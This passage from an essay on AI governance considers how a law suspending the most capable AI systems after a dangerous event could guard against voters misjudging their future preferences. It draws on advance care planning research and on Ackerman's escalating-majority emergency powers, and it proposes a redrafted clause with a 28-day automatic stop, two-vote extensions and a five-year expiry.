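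A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and discuss a policy, gives people time to think. The hospital trial suggests that time alone may change little, but an assembly also provides new information and other people's arguments, which the trial did not test. Much would depend on the witnesses. If the organisers invited only people who had coped well with losing a service, members might underestimate the burden, as McTaggart Cowan and colleagues worry their own respondents did. A fairer panel would include people in their first week without the service, others in their tenth, and some who never adjusted. No such witnesses exist yet for the suspension clause. The closest are the users who lost two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, though they could turn to other systems.

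### Asking again and preparing to decide later

Doctors can rely less on an old prediction by asking patients again, for example every year and after each hospital stay. This catches lasting changes of mind, but it takes time, and each new answer may reflect a passing state or a mistake. Planning conversations don't seem to remove the need to ask again. In the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who had a planning conversation between assessments were no less likely to change their preferences.

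Another suggestion is to record values instead of instructions, on the theory that values last longer. Murali and colleagues found that broad goals, such as extending life or relieving pain, changed about as often as preferences for particular treatments. Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning*, add that a wish for dignity or freedom from pain is usually too general to decide a case. Instructions, however, can be too specific. A patient with lung cancer may refuse a ventilator and then develop heart failure that a few days on one could treat.

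Sudore and Fried therefore think planning should mainly prepare people to make decisions when the time comes. Patients would choose someone to speak for them and discuss over several years which outcomes they hope for or fear. They would also agree on how much leeway that person has and whether there are any decisions he or she must never change. A directive can still be useful as one piece of evidence among several.

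This approach shifts the risk of misjudgment to a relative. Up to 76% of patients cannot take part in some or all of their end-of-life decisions, so a relative often has to decide, usually under great stress. The relative may misjudge what the patient would want, just as calm and frightened people misjudge one another, and may also be swayed by personal hopes. Leeway reduces the relative's guilt but leaves more room for these errors.

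A law can similarly combine leeway with fixed limits. Under the suspension clause, emergency hospitals might have to stay open, but officials could decide which systems the hospitals need. Every firm would then have a reason to argue that its service is essential.

### Short measures, further votes and expiry dates

Legislatures can also limit how long a calm decision lasts. The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to do this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorism in mind. The executive could use emergency powers alone for a week or two, after which they would lapse unless a majority of the legislature extended them for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a simple majority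 and later ones need 60%.

The scheme allows a fast response and makes it progressively harder for a frightened majority to prolong it. This helps if the main error is the hot-to-cold one. But if 65% of legislators rightly believed that a danger was continuing, the powers would lapse at the third extension. Rising majorities also guard only against suspensions that last too long. If people mainly feel the loss of their services, they are already inclined to end a suspension too early, and the scheme makes that easier.

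Another problem with voting soon after an emergency is that fear may be at its highest. Requiring two votes, some weeks apart, to lift the suspension would help. Suppose most citizens' settled view is to keep the suspension, but on 30% of days a passing mood produces a majority for lifting it. A single vote would lift it by mistake 30% of the time, while two votes would both go wrong only 9% of the time (0.3²), provided they were far enough apart for the mood to change. The rule makes things worse if the settled view is to lift the suspension and passing moods produce a majority against lifting it equally often. One vote would then fail to lift it 30% of the time, and two votes would fail 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²). The two-vote rule therefore suits decisions that are hard to reverse, where acting by mistake is worse than waiting.

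An expiry date deals with slower changes. If the suspension clause lapsed every five years unless voters renewed it, people who had since built businesses around AI systems could vote on it again, and people who had been too young the first time could vote on it too. But voters in a calm year would be no better at imagining fear than they were before, and voters who had just been through a frightening event would have trouble imagining calm. A country that neglected to hold the vote could also lose the clause just before it was needed.

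### The suspension clause redrafted

A new version of the clause could combine three of these devices:

1. **A short automatic suspension.** When the official body confirms a dangerous event, the most capable AI systems stop for 28 days. In the fourth week, after investigators have published their first findings, the legislature decides by simple majority whether to continue to day 90.
2. **Two votes for anything longer.** A suspension beyond 90 days or a permanent ban needs a majority in two votes at least 30 days apart. The legislature could hold them on days 55 and 85, so that the suspension would not lapse in between.
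3. **An expiry date.** The clause lapses after five years unless citizens renew it in a referendum.

| Device | Error it addresses | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days, then a vote | Calm voters mispredict what they will want in the later weeks | They may still mispredict the first 28 days, and legislators may misjudge the public |
| Two votes for anything longer | Frightened people expect their fear to last | Fear that lasts more than 30 days affects both votes |
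| Five-year expiry | An old vote no longer fits citizens' values or circumstances | Calm voters still underestimate fear and loss |

The vote taken in a calm state now decides only the first 28 days of the suspension instead of all 90. The voter whose loss falls from 20 to 8 after 21 days would want the suspension to continue by the fourth week. If the automatic period were only 14 days, the legislature would vote while she still opposed it. The 28-day period is chosen to fit this invented voter, and nobody has measured how quickly real citizens would adjust. The fourth-week vote would also take into account the later view of a voter who supported the suspension only while she was frightened.

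The legislature could also respond to new facts sooner. If engineers had already repaired the fault, it could end the suspension after four weeks instead of thirteen. The official body might be more willing to confirm an event if a false alarm led to a suspension of at most 28 days. But people who know that a vote is coming may put off finding other ways to manage, like the patients who hoped for a reversal of their colostomies. Companies would also have four weeks to lobby legislators.

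The redraft would disappoint citizens who approved the original clause because they expected to lose their nerve. They wanted the law to hold them to 90 days, not 28. A country could keep the 90 days for their sake, but it would then depend more on what voters had predicted while calm.
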